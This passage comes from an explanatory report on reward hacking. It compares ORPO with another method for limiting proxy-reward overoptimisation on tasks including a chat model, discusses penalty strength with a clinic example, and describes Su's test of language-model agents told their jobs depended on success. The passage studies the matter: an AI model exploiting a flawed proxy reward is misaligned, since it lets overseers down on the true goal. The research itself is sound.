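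|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chat model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The new method had the better worst case on every task, but a lower true reward on three of them, where the single proxy happened to work well. Its benefit was clearest in the pandemic simulation, where ORPO's policy did worse than the original one. The new method's worst case was still negative on every task, so it never guaranteed an improvement.

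Some of the new method's advantage came from a more accurate estimate of how far behaviour had moved. When Liu and colleagues used the same estimate in ORPO, its true reward in the pandemic simulation rose from −1.0 to 1.2, almost as high as the new method's.

On the chat task, an ensemble of reward models raised the true score only from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for the paper's method and 16.51 for ORPO. Such a small gain would be expected if the reward models shared blind spots, but the experiment did not test whether they did.

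### When a weaker penalty does better

If r is low, the best policy under Liu and colleagues' method stays close to the original, so a developer with a poor proxy should optimise it less. On the tomato task, the original policy had a true score of 5.96. Training that assumed a correlation of 0.4 raised the score to 8.24, but assuming 0.9, which trusted the proxy too much, lowered it to 0.37. Assuming 0.1 lowered it to 0.13. A cautious policy should have stayed near 5.96, so this last result was probably due to a difficulty in training rather than to caution itself.

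The case for a weaker penalty is even clearer for the hypothetical clinic that could hide harm at a logarithmic cost. Cutting its fine from $100 to $20 per recorded harm lowers what it saves by preventing ten harms only from $211 to $200, because it no longer gains from hiding them. The incentive to prevent harm falls by 5 percent, but the regulator regains a complete record and can use it to find clinics that need help.

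Sometimes a substitute action harms patients directly. In the version of Baker's model used earlier, a penalty of strength b leads the clinic to provide b units of safer care and b units of disputed paperwork, at a total cost of b². Suppose that nurses do the paperwork, and that each unit of it costs patients k units of care. The net benefit is

(1 − k) × b − b²

which is greatest at b = (1 − k)/2. When the paperwork does patients no harm, the best strength is one half. When k is 0.5, the best strength is a quarter, and a full-strength penalty is worse than none. A regulator that ignored the clinic's costs would still want a strong penalty as long as k stayed below 1, because patients would gain more from the extra care than they lost. Above 1, it should not penalise this measure at all.

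A stronger penalty is also wasted on an agent that can't do better with the means it has. In Su's experiment with language models, some instructions said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the standard set-up, verified success was 90 percent without this message and 87 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models could not actually earn or lose anything, so this tested only the effect of the wording. Su then gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to reason, and let the agent retry after a failed check. On scheduling, the one kind of task with room for improvement, success rose from 60 to 100 percent. Across all tasks, this set-up cost 4.8 times as much and the value obtained per unit of cost fell by three quarters, so better means may not be worth the cost where the agent already succeeds most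 of the time.
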